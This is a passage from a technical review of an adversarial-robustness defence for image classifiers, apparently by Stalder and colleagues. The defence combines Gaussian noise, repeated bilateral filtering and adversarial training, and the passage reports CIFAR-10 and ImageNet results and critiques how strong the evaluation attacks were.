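The strongest recent results for filtering come from combining it with random noise and adversarial training. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.032 (a standard deviation of about 0.18) to each pixel value, then apply a bilateral filter many times. They do this during both training and inference.

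A bilateral filter is a blur that smooths faint texture but preserves strong edges, because it avoids mixing pixels of very different brightness. It multiplies each neighbour's usual weight by exp(−D²/(2s²)), where D is the difference in brightness and s controls how quickly the weight falls as D grows. With s = 0.05, the value used for most of the passes, a neighbour that differs by 8/255 keeps 82% of its weight, while one across an edge of 0.3 keeps about a hundred-millionth.

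#### The argument for combining them

Stalder and colleagues argue that the regions of error that defeat noise differ in shape from those that defeat filtering. They hold the total volume of perturbations that fool the network constant and ask which arrangement of that volume would do the most damage.

1. An ideal filter pushes a perturbed image back towards the original. The worst case is a thin filament of errors that reaches very close to the image, so that the filter cannot push the attacked image clear of it.
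2. Noise moves the attacked image in a random direction. It easily knocks the image out of a thin filament, and the worst case is a compact ball of errors around the attacked image.
3. To beat both defences, the errors would have to form a ball close to the original image, which takes more volume than beating either one.

The argument helps intuition, but real filters and networks do not satisfy its assumptions. The ideal filter leaves every natural image unchanged and shrinks every deviation from one. If a slightly brighter copy of a photograph is also a natural image, the filter would have to both preserve and shrink the difference between them, which is impossible. At best, it can shrink deviations that lead away from natural images, and an attacker can still use the others.

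The bilateral filter can even amplify a change. Suppose three pixels in a row have brightness 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the filter averages over just these three, and s is 0.05. If the attacker slightly changes the middle pixel's brightness, its filtered value changes by about 1.6 times as much, because the filter gives more weight to the neighbour whose brightness is now closer.

The noise argument also assumes that the errors hardly extend beyond the attacker's budget. On CIFAR-10, noise of this strength has a length of about 10, which is 20 times the usual ℓ2 budget. It therefore moves every image far outside the region the theory describes. If the boundary is nearly flat, as Fawzi and colleagues found for several networks, an image that has just crossed it stays on the wrong side after about half of all noise draws, so noise offers much less protection than the theory suggests.

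#### Each part on its own

Stalder and colleagues first tested the components without adversarial training on EfficientNet-B0, a fairly small network. The table uses an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03. The first attack runs 10 steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD, which sets the step size automatically. The second runs 50 steps and averages the gradient over two noise draws at each step.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | 10-step attack | 50-step attack with averaging |
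|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG compression | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Bilateral filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Bilateral filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then bilateral filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise, then 50 filter passes at test time | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

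Bilateral or JPEG filtering alone gives almost no protection. Filtering adds more protection when combined with noise, an effect Stalder and colleagues call supralinear. The effect did not appear in their second test, on ten ImageNet classes, where accuracy under the 10-step attack was 38.2% with noise alone and 37.9% with noise and filtering.

The last row shows that the 10-step attack was too weak. The adversarially trained network has no random component, so averaging over noise cannot affect it. Its accuracy still fell from 48.1% to 40.3% under the second attack, so the 10-step attack had missed some errors within the budget. The preprocessor lost 16.5 points, about twice as much, and its final accuracy was well below that of adversarial training.

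#### Results with adversarial training

The main experiments add the preprocessor to Wide ResNets (WRNs) trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million synthetic images. The names give each network's depth and width. The last column shows results under a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over noise draws.

| Network | Filter passes, training / test | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
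|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | none | 87.44% | 58.28% | – |
| WRN-28-4 | 10 / 50 | 86.32% | 67.24% | 62.36% |
| WRN-28-10 | none | 88.96% | 61.60% | – |
| WRN-28-10 | 10 / 50 | 87.70% | 68.56% | 63.68% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 / 80 | 88.24% | 69.60% | 67.2% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | none | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 20 / 80 | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 20 / 100 | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |

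Under standard AutoAttack, the largest network scores 0.6 points higher than Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which scores 73.71%. After averaging over the noise, the largest network scores 0.7 points lower. Its clean accuracy is also 3.6 points lower. The case for the method is therefore its efficiency, since the network is about half the size and took about 35% as much computation to train.

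The smaller networks lost more under averaging. The networks with 10 and 50 filter passes each fell by 4.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the largest. A little under half of the apparent gain survived with 10 passes, and less than a third with 50. Stalder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrinks as networks get larger. One explanation they offer is that large networks trained for a long time learn similar filtering by themselves.

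#### How strong were the attacks?

All these figures come from the designers' own tests, which included TABPDA, an attack designed to break this defence. TABPDA combines the ideas behind BPDA and EOT, but it leaves out the noise and attacks the network through the bilateral filter alone, instead of averaging over many noisy images. The reasoning is that the noise averages to zero, so the filtered clean image should equal the average output of the whole preprocessor.

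That would be true for a linear blur, but a bilateral filter is not linear. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, while the filter's tolerance is 0.1 in the first pass and 0.05 afterwards, so the filter treats much of the noise as edges and smooths a noisy image quite differently from a clean one. The attack also computes gradients for noise-free inputs, which the network never saw in training.

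The attack seems weak even without these problems. On the ten ImageNet classes, it left an undefended network with 16.1% accuracy, compared with 10.9% under the 10-step attack. That network has no noise or filter to work around, so the difference must come from the attack's basic procedure, which was limited to 10 iterations.

Under the other attacks, the preprocessor's advantage grew at budgets above 8/255, for which the networks had not been trained, but under TABPDA this extra advantage largely disappeared. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the bilateral filter produced the extra gain at large budgets and against ℓ2 attacks by masking gradients. They consider much of the remaining gain genuine, because the preprocessor still added at least 5.5 points at the standard budget under every attack they tried.

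That is possible, particularly for the noise, but accuracy could still be much lower under a stronger attack. The averaging attack for which they list settings used two noise draws per step, whereas Tramèr and colleagues used 40 against ME-Net. Stalder and colleagues also acknowledge that masking hinders the PGD attack used to train their networks. A stronger test would average over many fresh noise draws per step, use the real filter, and run until accuracy stops falling. Because up to 100 filter passes may weaken the gradient, it should also try replacing the filter with the identity when computing gradients. It should include low-frequency perturbations too, since the filter removes these least.

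Randomised smoothing could replace part of this uncertainty with a proof, since its certificate still holds when a filter is applied after the noise. At this noise level, the winning class would need about 99.7% of the votes across noisy copies to certify a radius of 0.5. Stalder and colleagues instead classify a single noisy copy, because they consider that voting requires too much computation for systems that have to respond quickly.
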